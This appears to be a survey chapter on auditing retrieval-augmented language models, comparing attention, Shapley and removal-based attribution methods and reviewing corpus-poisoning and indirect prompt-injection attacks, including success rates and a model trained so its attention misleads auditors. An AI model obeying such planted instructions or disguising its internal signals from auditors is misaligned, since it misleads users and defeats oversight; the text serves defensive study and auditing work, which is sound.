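*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the main papers in the dispute shared a narrow idea of explanation: identifying the input tokens most responsible for a prediction. Saliency methods, which include gradients and the removal of inputs, are designed to do this. The best reason to use attention instead is that it saves computation, since the model has already produced the weights. Gradients also aren't always more faithful. *ICE* (2026), which judges explanations by intervening on the input, found that gradients did better for one model in French, while attention and gradients were close for another in German.

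A developer can also train a model so that its attention looks harmless. Training could penalise attention to certain tokens while still rewarding predictions that depend on them. A model can meet both demands if the information passes to neighbouring positions, where later layers pick it up. As part of their tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to have misleading attention. Their results make such weights look less convincing as explanations, but an auditor who checked only the attention weights of someone else's model would have no protection against this kind of training.

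### Comparisons with removal

Testing whether attention tracks influence in practice requires comparing it with the effect of removing text. Chlenski and colleagues did this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage. They removed one sentence at a time from 3,270 prompts, 27,516 sentences in all, and recorded the change in $\ell$. They scored a sentence's attention by summing the weights from the prompt's last position to the sentence's tokens and averaging over all heads and layers.

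They report agreement as $r^2$, the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for.

| Comparison between two models on BoolQ | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Attention in one, attention in the other | 0.904 |
| Removal effects in one, removal effects in the other | 0.451 |
| Attention in one, removal effects in the other | 0.002 |

Attention in one model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's removal effects. Using maximum weights or rollout instead of averages made no real difference. Attention patterns were very similar across models, so an auditor who compared attention in two open models would find the similarity reassuring, but it would be very weak evidence of which references influenced the output.

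But the 0.002 probably understates how well attention tracks influence. The formula gives a negative removal effect to a sentence that pushes the model towards "false", while attention is never negative. Suppose three sentences have effects of +2, −2 and 0 and attention scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The correlation is zero, even though the two sentences that matter get the most attention. If the signs were ignored, the correlation would be 1.

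The test also covered whole prompts, including the instructions, whereas an auditor of a retrieval system mainly wants to compare references. Another internal signal, the distance that a removal moved the model's state, accounted for 10.8% of the variation in the size of another model's removal effects over whole prompts, and 42.5% over passage sentences alone. Attention might predict these effects better with the same restriction. Each comparison used one model's attention to predict a different model's behaviour, which is harder than predicting the same model's behaviour. The attention measurements come from five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

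Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared attention with removal-based methods within the same model, using questions and summaries based on text in the prompt. Earlier work had found that average attention came close to removal-based methods for some models but was very inaccurate for others. In their own tests, it did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. Plain averages of attention can therefore work, but they need to be checked for each model.

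Other experiments change the attention itself. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) shifted 16% to 24% of the attention in four models towards function tokens, such as commas, that were already in the text. Three models did not improve, and in the fourth the net effect was about zero. Inserting new commas did help. The paper's explanation is that extra attention to an existing position can't change what is stored there. This is good evidence against trying to control a model by adjusting its average attention, but function tokens carry little content of their own, so moving attention from one reference to another might have more effect.

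*Warranted Attention* (2026) intervened on attention to retrieved passages. It measured the effect with a score between 0 and 1 for how highly a system ranks the passages that support an answer. Removing attention on the supporting passages lowered the score by 0.0030, and removing attention on the other passages raised it by 0.0034. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny. The paper also notes that a passage can attract attention merely by sharing many words with the question, which anyone writing a passage can arrange.

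### Calibrating attention against removal

Since heads differ so much in usefulness, Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned how much to rely on each one. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text s as

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention from the output to s in head h of layer l, and $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. To set the coefficients, they took 2,000 training examples, removed random parts of the text 32 times in each, and adjusted $\theta$ until the scores predicted how the probability of the output changed.

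With these coefficients, attention did about as well as methods that perform many removals for each new answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini. The attention weights already contained the same information, but averaging them had hidden it.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the compute of a run, while removal methods of similar quality need at least 32 runs. AT2 therefore uses less compute overall after roughly 2,000 answers, which a busy system might produce in an hour.

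The evidence is mixed on how well the coefficients transfer to new tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the target task. Wang and colleagues got weaker results from AT2 in their own tests, which included texts planted by attackers. They suspect that different heads matter for different tasks. An auditor who expects attacks should probably include some in the calibration data.

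AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues' method, needs no training. It averages the attention weights of only the most-attended tokens in each text. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the texts, so that texts which each suffice for the answer compete for attention less often. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, its precision (the share of the texts it selected that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct texts that it selected) were both 0.95. TracLLM, a leading removal-based method, scored 0.80 on both. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer and TracLLM took over 100.

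Attention can also help show whether a model relied on its references at all. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tries to detect when a model relies on memory instead of retrieved text. The average attention to the context in each layer gave an AUROC of 0.846 for Mistral and 0.784 for Llama, while a gradient measure did no better than chance. Attention is therefore useful for choosing which answers to inspect, but not reliable enough to settle any single case.

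All of these uses are safer when nobody has a reason to manipulate the signal. Choudhary and colleagues expect attacks to leave traces in attention, because steering an answer tends to concentrate attention on the planted text. They could partly suppress these traces by designing attacks to avoid them. Wang and colleagues report that AttnTrace withstood an attack optimised against it, but that doesn't guarantee it would withstand others.

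An auditor can limit this risk by using attention only to decide which references to test first. With ten references, removing each in turn takes ten extra runs, while removing only the two with the highest calibrated attention scores, one at a time, takes two. If neither removal changes the answer, the auditor can test the other eight, and the total is still ten runs.

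## Measuring influence by removing and tracing references

If an auditor suspects a reference, they can remove it from the prompt and run the model again. The change in the output is the reference's influence.

To put a number on it, let N be the retrieved set, and let v(S) be the probability that the model generates the original output when the prompt contains only the references in S. The leave-one-out score of reference i is

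$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

If the output has a probability of 0.8 with the full set and 0.1 without reference i, the score is 0.7.

The auditor also has to decide whether to remove the reference from the prompt or from the collection. Removing it from the prompt leaves k − 1 references and helps explain the answer by showing how that reference affected it. Removing it from the collection and repeating the search shows whether deleting it would fix the answer. The retriever fills the gap with the next passage in its ranking, and if that passage makes the same false claim, the wrong answer comes back.

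### References that can replace one another

Suppose references A and B each contain the answer, C is irrelevant, and the model needs at least one of A and B to answer. Then v is 1 for any set that contains A or B, and 0 otherwise. Removing any single reference still leaves A or B, so leave-one-out gives all three a score of 0, even though removing A and B together would change the answer.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this problem. If the references are added to an empty prompt one at a time, each can be credited with the change in v when it is added. A reference's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

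| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, write the general formula as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\right]$$

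where R is a set of references already in the prompt and n is the number of references. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of R come before i.

An auditor who only removes references one at a time (leave-one-out) could easily miss an attack that gets five interchangeable passages into the retrieved set. Removing one passage leaves four with the same effect, so each scores 0, while its Shapley value is 1/5. Wang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with 50 retrieved passages and five planted ones per question, using each method to pick the five most influential. Leave-one-out found 24% of the planted passages, compared with 82% for an approximate Shapley value. Picking at random would find about 10%.

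References can also depend on each other. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, the model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 1, because removing either one changes the answer. Each passage's Shapley value is 1/2, the same as for A and B above. An auditor therefore can't tell from Shapley values alone whether deleting one reference would change the answer.

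### Estimating influence with fewer runs

An exact Shapley value requires v for every subset of references, which means 1,024 subsets for ten references and about 10¹⁵ for 50. One can instead average over a random sample of orders, but each order still takes about one run per reference, so 20 orders of 50 references would take roughly 1,000 runs to explain a single answer.

#### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a simple model to the results of random removals. Their method removes each piece of text with a probability of one half, records the probability of the original response, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then looks for weights $w_i$ such that

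$$\log\frac{v(S)}{1-v(S)} \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, unlike a probability. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few pieces of text. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough to pick out the two that mattered.

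Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. They also checked whether the weights predicted the effects of new random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention and gradients. When they planted an instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

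Duplicates make this harder. If five interchangeable passages each have a 50% chance of removal, the answer disappears only when all five are missing, which happens on average in one run out of 32. In the simplified case where v is always 0 or 1, an ordinary least-squares fit to v gives each copy a weight of 1/16, much less than its Shapley value of 1/5.

#### TracLLM

TracLLM reduces the number of runs by testing groups of passages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it

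1. splits them into 8 groups of 25;
2. scores each group as if it were a single reference;
3. keeps the five groups with the highest scores;
4. halves each remaining group and returns to step 2, until only single passages are left.

This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores, compared with 200 passage scores for a direct method. Each score still takes several runs if the auditor uses Shapley values.

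TracLLM also averages only the highest 20% of a group's credits instead of all of them. If five passages are interchangeable, each comes before the other four in a fifth of all orders, so averaging its top 20% of credits gives it a score of 1 instead of the ordinary Shapley value of 1/5. Finally, TracLLM takes the highest of three scores: this one, leave-one-out, and the probability of the output when the prompt contains only that text.

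Wang and colleagues proved that, with exact Shapley values, the search finds every decisive text when any one of them is enough for the answer or when the answer needs all of them. The proof also assumes that the search returns at least as many texts as there are decisive ones. Real cases can mix the two situations, and an auditor won't know in advance how many texts are decisive. The researchers therefore remove the texts found, check whether the output changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions and five texts per search, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the affected passages.

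#### Methods that read attention

AttnTrace and AT2 use attention weights, which measure influence poorly in their raw form. AttnTrace scores each text by its five most-attended tokens and averages the scores over 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the texts. If 50 passages include five planted copies, each copy competes for attention with four others in the full prompt, but with an average of 1.6 in a subset that includes it.

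The tokens that receive the most attention are often full stops. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these positions to gather the content of a sentence. If so, an auditor who excluded punctuation from the calculation would lose much of the signal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2, which learns coefficients for attention heads, using the same two measures as for ContextCite on 400 examples per dataset. They did not test AT2 on planted texts.

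### Results on planted texts

The team that developed TracLLM and AttnTrace tested all these methods on planted texts, using Llama 3.1 8B. Each method selected five texts per answer. In the Natural Questions test, the attacker planted five false passages per question. In the MuSiQue test, the attacker inserted an instruction five times, and the researchers split the long documents into 100-word passages. A passage counts as planted if it contains any part of an inserted instruction. P is precision and R is recall.

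| Method | Model runs per answer | Natural Questions: P / R | Seconds | MuSiQue: P / R | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per text | 0.24 / 0.24 | 32.5 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Each text alone | One per text, with short prompts | 0.87 / 0.87 | 1.8 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Sampled Shapley | 5 to 10 orders of all texts | 0.82 / 0.82 | 152.2 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 500 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 179.5 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 |
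| TracLLM | Grows with the logarithm of the number of texts | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144.2 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 |
| Average attention | One | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | Less than one, after training | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.7 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 |
| AttnTrace | 30, each on 40% of the texts | 0.96 / 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 |

Running the model on each text alone took a small fraction of TracLLM's time and did almost as well, because each planted text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that misled GPT-4o-mini only in combination, the single-text test found 36% of the planted texts and TracLLM found 91%. AttnTrace found 99% in a later test of the same kind.

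AT2 beat plain average attention on planted instructions but did clearly worse on planted false passages, so learned weights for attention heads are not always an improvement.

A method's precision can look poor simply because of how many texts it must return. If an attacker plants one passage and the method always returns five, precision can't exceed 0.20. TracLLM scored 0.18 in that situation, with a recall of 0.92.

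A more practical measure is whether removing the texts that tracing identifies stops the attack. With three planted passages per question on Natural Questions, removing the five texts TracLLM identified lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 7%. Without any attack, the outputs contained the target answer 5% of the time.

AttnTrace has also worked on a real case. The newspaper Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to write positive reviews. Wang and colleagues had a model review one of these papers, 18,350 words long, and AttnTrace located the hidden instruction in 36.2 seconds.

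### Token-influence tracing

All these methods start from an output that the auditor wants to explain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, developed TRACE, which looks for coordinated references before the model answers. It measures the influence of a token by the size of a gradient:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \right\rVert$$

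Here $x_i$ is the token's embedding, and $y$ is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:".

TRACE finds the five most influential tokens in each retrieved document and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. If the same phrase appears in enough documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase as $y$. It raises an alert if influential tokens again recur across documents. These tokens often spell out the answer the attacker wanted.

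Across three models and three datasets, TRACE detected 88% of attacks at a balanced setting, with false alarms on 13% of clean retrieved sets. It took about 1 second per question for two of the models and 9 seconds for the third. Its results are not comparable with the table above because it flags whole retrieved sets. The test was fairly easy, since the system retrieved only five documents and the attacker had planted five per question. Chen and colleagues warn that TRACE is less sensitive to attacks with fewer planted documents, and that single-document attacks are outside its scope.

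The false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 questions were attacked, the balanced setting would give about 88 true alerts and 1,300 false ones.

Unlike AttnTrace, TRACE has to ignore punctuation. Full stops recur in every document, so they look like coordination. When Chen and colleagues included punctuation, the false-positive rate rose from 13% to 73%.

### Why a citation can name the wrong reference

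Many systems ask the model to cite the references behind its answer, but these citations may not show which references influenced it. The model generates citations as text, and existing methods train or prompt it to cite passages that support a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which identifies the passages that caused the model to make the statement.

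Wang and colleagues give an example in which the reference that supports an answer may not be the one that influenced it. A user asks when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One reference announces the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. The announcement would support the answer even if the model had followed the instruction. A model can also misread a passage and make a false statement that nothing in the prompt supports. A search for support would then find nothing, but removing references could still identify the passage.

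Citations by Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 0.22 on planted instructions in MuSiQue. GPT-4o's citations had a precision of 0.74 on those instructions and 0.88 on false passages planted in Natural Questions. Its precision on the false passages fell to 0.50 when they also included an instruction not to cite them. An attacker can therefore influence what a model cites as well as what it answers.

It is still worth checking whether influential references support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the most influential passages, then asked the model whether those passages supported its answer. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking the same question about the whole context. An auditor could also compare a system's citations with the references that removal tests identify as influential, and look closely at any mismatch.

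### Tracing after a reported error

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator needs to find the texts responsible for it in the whole collection. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), the paper on a system called RAGOrigin, describes a typical case in which a user asks who runs OpenAI and receives the answer "Tim Cook". The user reports the question and the answer, and the operator uses them to search for the planted texts.

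*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system, RAGForensics. It repeats the original search and gives a language model each of the top k texts, along with the question and the reported wrong answer. The model judges whether the text leads to that answer. RAGForensics sets aside the flagged texts and searches again until it has k texts that the model considers harmless. With k = 5 and five planted passages, this would take two rounds and ten calls if the model made no mistakes.

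RAGForensics needs no access to the parameters of the retriever or the model. Its judge assesses what a text supports but doesn't measure the text's influence on the original answer. This can be an advantage when cleaning up a collection, because a planted passage that ranked sixth had no influence on the answer but would enter the prompt as soon as the operator deleted one of the first five.

Chen and colleagues reimplemented RAGForensics with small open models. This version detected 85% to 99% of attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE was faster and detected 95% to 100%, but it ran at a sensitive setting, and the comparison gives no false-positive rates for RAGForensics.

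Both RAGForensics and RAGOrigin depend on someone reporting the error. A successful attack produces an answer that users believe, so many of them will have no reason to report it.

### Causing an answer and being malicious

Finding the reference that caused an answer doesn't show that anyone meant harm. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model's context included a Reddit joke, whose author was not attacking a search engine. A malicious reference can also be retrieved but have no effect on the answer because the model ignores it.

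This difference tends to be hard to see in tests on planted texts, because the researchers already know which texts are malicious and count a method as correct when it flags them. In ordinary use, a method that always flags five texts will do so even when nobody has attacked the system.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when honest documents agree. They collected 17 retrieved sets in which at least three passages supported the right answer, and ran TRACE on each with three models. TRACE raised false alarms in 20 of the 51 runs. In 16 of those, it correctly found what was driving the model, but flagged it as suspicious even though it was the right answer and not an attack.

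An auditor therefore needs separate evidence of malice. Useful evidence includes who added the text and when, whether the same account added similar text elsewhere, and whether independent sources contradict it. A passage that gives instructions to an AI model is also suspicious in a way that an outdated encyclopaedia article is not.

Measuring influence first can make malicious passages easier to find. When Wang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, a detector of planted instructions, on long documents, it flagged every clean one. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked most influential, its false-positive rate fell to 6%, though it then missed up to 21% of some types of attack. Because DataSentinel looks for instructions, it could still miss a passage that states a falsehood.

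### An audit protocol

#### What to log

Removal tests are only possible if the operator has kept enough information to repeat the original run. For each answer, the log should include

- the question and the complete prompt, including any instructions that the user doesn't see;
- the text of every reference as the model received it, with its source and the date it entered the collection;
- the similarity scores and the order of the references;
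- a few references that ranked just below the cut-off;
- the versions of the model, the retriever and the collection;
- the generation settings and the output, with token probabilities if available.

The log should save the text of each web page, not just a link, because the page's owner can change the text after the model has used it. It should also include the references below the cut-off, which show what would have replaced a deleted one. If an agent searched several times, the log should cover every round.

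#### Which removals to run

For a retrieved set of about ten references, an auditor can proceed as follows.

1. Run the original prompt several times to see how much the answer varies by itself.
2. Run it without references. If the answer stays the same, the model may have taken it from its own parameters.
3. Run it with each reference alone.
4. Remove each reference in turn.
5. Remove all references that make the same claim, as a group.
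6. If the cause is still unclear, use ContextCite or TracLLM.
7. Remove every reference identified so far and generate a new answer. Then delete them from a copy of the collection, repeat the search and generate another.

Apart from repetitions, steps 2 to 4 take 21 runs for ten references. Their results are most useful together.

| Does the reference produce the answer alone? | Does removing it change the answer? | Likely explanation |
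|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No other reference is enough without it |
| Yes | No | Other references, or the model's own knowledge, are also enough |
| No | Yes | The answer needs it together with something else |
| No | No | It has little influence, or another reference can take its place in a combination |

Removing a reference also shortens the prompt and moves the others, which can itself change the output's probability. To control for this, the auditor can instead replace the reference with an irrelevant passage of the same length.

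A model that writes out its reasoning before answering should write new reasoning in every run. If the auditor removes a reference but keeps the old reasoning, anything the model copied from that reference stays in the prompt.

#### How to validate the method

Before relying on any method, the auditor should test it on planted references in a copy of the system. Invented facts about invented people work well because they can't have been in the model's training data. The tests should include single passages, several passages that make the same claim in different words, and pairs that change the answer only when both are present. They should also include sets of honest references that agree, to measure false alarms.

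The auditor can then report precision, recall, and the attack success rate after removal. With 100 independent planted references and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so a much smaller test would be of little use for comparing two good methods.

#### What stays hidden in a closed model

An auditor who can access only a model's text output can't read its attention weights or gradients, and may not get probabilities either. TracLLM can compare outputs by BLEU, a measure of word overlap, but a small difference in overlap could be due to chance. If the original answer appears in eight of ten runs with a reference and seven of ten without it, the difference is very weak evidence that the reference influenced the answer.

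Another option is to trace a closed model's answer through an open model. Wang and colleagues used AttnTrace with Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers from five closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On Natural Questions, they found 93% to 100% of the planted passages. This presumably worked well because the passages misled most models in the same way. The match between models may be much weaker for ordinary text, since Chlenski and colleagues found that removal effects in one model only partly predicted those in another.

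A provider may also change the model without notice or add hidden instructions to the prompt, and either could make an old answer impossible to reproduce. If the provider also runs the search and doesn't disclose which references it retrieved, the auditor has no references to remove. The auditor can then only change pages they control and see whether the system's answers change too.

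## Adversarial references

The tests of tracing methods used attacks that the researchers had planted themselves. How often such attacks succeed depends on two conditions, which Zou and colleagues set out when they presented PoisonedRAG. The retriever has to return the adversarial reference for the question, and the model then has to give the attacker's answer. If a reference outside the retrieved set has no effect, the attack success rate is a product:

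$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the retriever returns an adversarial reference for 90% of questions and the model follows it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds on 45% of questions.

A model may not give the attacker's answer even when the retriever returns the planted text. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted texts that an earlier method had optimised only for similarity to the question. The retriever returned them for at least 99% of questions, but four OpenAI models gave the attacker's answer for 1% to 10%.

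Zou and colleagues test the second condition by giving the model only the adversarial reference, because a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. In practice, the prompt usually contains honest references too, and the attack succeeds only if the model follows the adversarial text over them. Experiments that put a false text straight into the prompt, as ClashEval did, skip retrieval and measure only whether the model accepts the text.

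### What attackers want

In most experiments, the attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. Zou and colleagues' examples include recommending one brand over its competitors and claiming that a healthy company is close to bankruptcy.

Other attackers try to make the system refuse to answer. In a blocking attack (also called denial of service), the planted text leads the model to reply "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. Some versions aim to block every question that contains a certain word, such as a company's name. Unlike most wrong answers, a refusal is easy for the user to notice.

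An attacker may also want to change the opinion an answer expresses. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists several methods that steer the stance or emotional tone of an output. These methods are harder to score because there is no single wrong answer to look for.

Finally, the planted text can contain an instruction meant for the model. This is called indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from retrieved content instead of the user. Since everything arrives in one prompt, the model has to decide which sentences to obey and which to treat as evidence. The hidden requests for positive reviews in research papers were attempts at this. If the model is an agent, obeying can mean taking an action, such as calling a tool.

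Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 describe attacks with a broad target, such as all future questions about some topic or as many private records as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers deal with such targets. In most of the experiments below, the attacker knows the exact question in advance, which makes it easier to get a text retrieved.

### Why softmax weighting is exposed

When a system combines references with a softmax, the text of a reference affects both its weight and its content. In an attention head, the model computes a token's key and its value from the same vector $x_i$:

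$$k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Whoever writes the text can therefore influence both the token's weight and what the head passes on. The same is true of REALM, where the passage's embedding determines its weight and its words determine the prediction.

Suppose nine honest references have a score of 2 and one adversarial reference has a score of 5. The adversarial one gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9e^2} = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-3}} \approx 0.69$$

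and each honest one gets 0.034. In a plain average, all ten would have a weight of 0.10. If the honest references give a wrong answer a probability of 0.05 and the adversarial one gives it 1, the softmax mixture gives the wrong answer about 0.71, compared with 0.145 for the plain average.

More generally, if one of k references leads all the others by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + (k-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

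which reaches one half when $\Delta = \ln(k-1)$. That is a lead of 2.2 for ten references and 4.6 for a hundred. Ninety more honest references would therefore cost the attacker only 2.4 points of score.

A real language model has many attention heads with different keys, rather than a single softmax over ten references, so a text that scores high in one head may score low in another. Models also usually rescale their vectors before each attention step, which limits how large a score can get. In REPLUG's formula, the scores are cosines, so one reference among ten could never have a weight above 0.45. With more ordinary cosines of 0.9 for the adversarial reference and 0.5 for the rest, its weight would be 0.14.

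The calculation shows that one reference can dominate a softmax, but only experiments can show how often this happens.

A few experiments bear on whether bounded scores help, though at the retrieval stage. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found retrieval by dot product more vulnerable than retrieval by cosine, especially when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters. CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues that does not use those parameters, succeeded 94% to 97% of the time with either measure. Bounding the score seems to help mainly against attackers who can optimise a text for a known retriever.

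### Getting retrieved

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval alone, without generating answers, in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They took 623 queries from SciFact and NFCorpus, two research collections of a few thousand documents each, and planted up to five documents aimed at each query. They scored the search by nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

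Five planted documents, about 0.1% of a collection, lowered the scores of three older types of retriever by 40% to 62%. A small embedding model's score on SciFact also dropped, from 0.713 to 0.269, and the model returned at least one planted document in the top ten for every query.

The planted documents displaced less of the genuine evidence than this suggests. With a hybrid of two older methods, 66.3% of SciFact queries had a relevant document in the top ten before the attack, and 54.7% still did afterward. In those cases, a model would have received the evidence and the planted documents together, and the outcome would have depended on which it followed.

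Attackers often succeeded when they knew only part of the query. On 162 longer SciFact queries, attackers who knew two of the informative words, about a fifth of the total, got a document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, the rate rose to 89.5%.

Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that shared too many words with the query. One threshold cut the share of SciFact queries with a planted document to 5.3% when attackers knew four words. But it lowered the hybrid search's score on the clean collection from 0.465 to 0.082. Legitimate documents that answer a query tend to share its words too, so the rule rejected many of them.

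The planted documents in this test were not written to look natural, and they competed with few others because the collection held only a few thousand documents. The test also did not measure what a model would have done with them.

### From five planted passages to one

Most later work compares itself with the PoisonedRAG attack (2024). Zou and colleagues reported that it had a 97% success rate on Natural Questions after they planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468. The model reads only the retrieved passages, so a few planted texts can be a majority of what it reads. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 of these questions in an ordinary system that retrieved five passages, most had fewer than three passages with the right answer. If all five planted texts were retrieved, they would outnumber the correct passages and break the minority assumption, which is that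 fewer than half of the retrieved references are adversarial.

Later attacks use one document per question, which is harder. *One Shot Dominance* lists three obstacles: the other retrieved documents may all support the right answer, the model may already have learned it in training, and the planted text may read unnaturally.

CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions in tests with five retrieved references. The tests used 100 questions from each of three test sets and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). PoisonedRAG, limited to one text in the same tests, succeeded for 48% to 83%. Raising the number of retrieved references from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate.

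*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents another single-document attack, AuthChain. Its planted document also had to be retrieved from the full collections. Averaged over six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions. These figures may be a little high, because an output counted as a success if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere, even in a sentence that rejected it.

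In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier attacks alongside their own on four small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters), so some of these claims can be compared. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with one planted document per question.

| Attack | Success in the 2025 papers | Success in the ToxicRAG tests |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text | 52–69% | 30–46% |
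| CorruptRAG, first version | 89–97% | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 85–95% | 73–77% |
| AuthChain | 77.8% on average | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | – | 86–91% |

The 2025 figures for PoisonedRAG come from the CorruptRAG paper. The success rate of the first version of CorruptRAG fell by around 40 points. The models, the retriever and the scoring all differed, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, but an attack's success rate clearly depends on the set-up. In each paper, the attack it introduces performs best.

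In the Natural Questions part of the ToxicRAG tests, the planted documents had little competition for retrieval. Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages along with the 100 planted documents, so almost half the collection was adversarial. They state that these results do not describe retrieval from the full collection.

In their MS-MARCO test, which had 9,139 clean passages, the retriever missed the planted documents for many questions. We can therefore roughly separate the two conditions by dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate, as shown in the last column.

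| Attack | Retriever returned a planted document | Attack succeeded | Success, given retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text | 88% | 34–43% | 39–49% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 83% | 28–45% | 34–54% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 83% | 58–62% | 70–75% |
| AuthChain | 77% | 53–61% | 69–79% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 61–63% | 92–95% |

The attacks rank in almost the opposite order in the second and last columns. PoisonedRAG's documents were the easiest to retrieve and among the least persuasive, while ToxicRAG's were retrieved least often but nearly always prevailed. An operator who looked only at similarity would misjudge which attacks are most persuasive.

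The last column is approximate. The retrieval rate counts any planted document, including one written for a different question, and each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions. The runs may also have used different questions for different attacks. A 5-point gap might therefore not be real, though a 40-point gap probably is.

The attacker can also split a false claim across documents. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models were more vulnerable to an attack in which the false conclusion followed only from two documents read together.

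### When honest passages are plentiful

Zhang and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 13 attacks on five standard test sets, then added extra passages with the right answer to the collection, first a moderate number and then a large one. The most useful result is how these additions affected the attacks. The system used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five passages. Each cell below gives the average number of planted passages among the five retrieved on Natural Questions, followed by the attack success rate.

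| Attack | Original collection | Moderate expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 4.8 places, 62% | 2.4 places, 11% | 1.0 places, 3% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 4.8 places, 88% | 2.0 places, 50% | 0.9 places, 20% |
| Planted instruction | 4.6 places, 94% | 1.0 places, 16% | 0.4 places, 8% |
| Blocking by a planted text | 4.2 places, 87% | 1.3 places, 5% | 0.7 places, 4% |

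(The paper gives retrieval as an F1 score. The conversion to places assumes five planted passages per question, which its perfect F1 scores on HotpotQA imply.)

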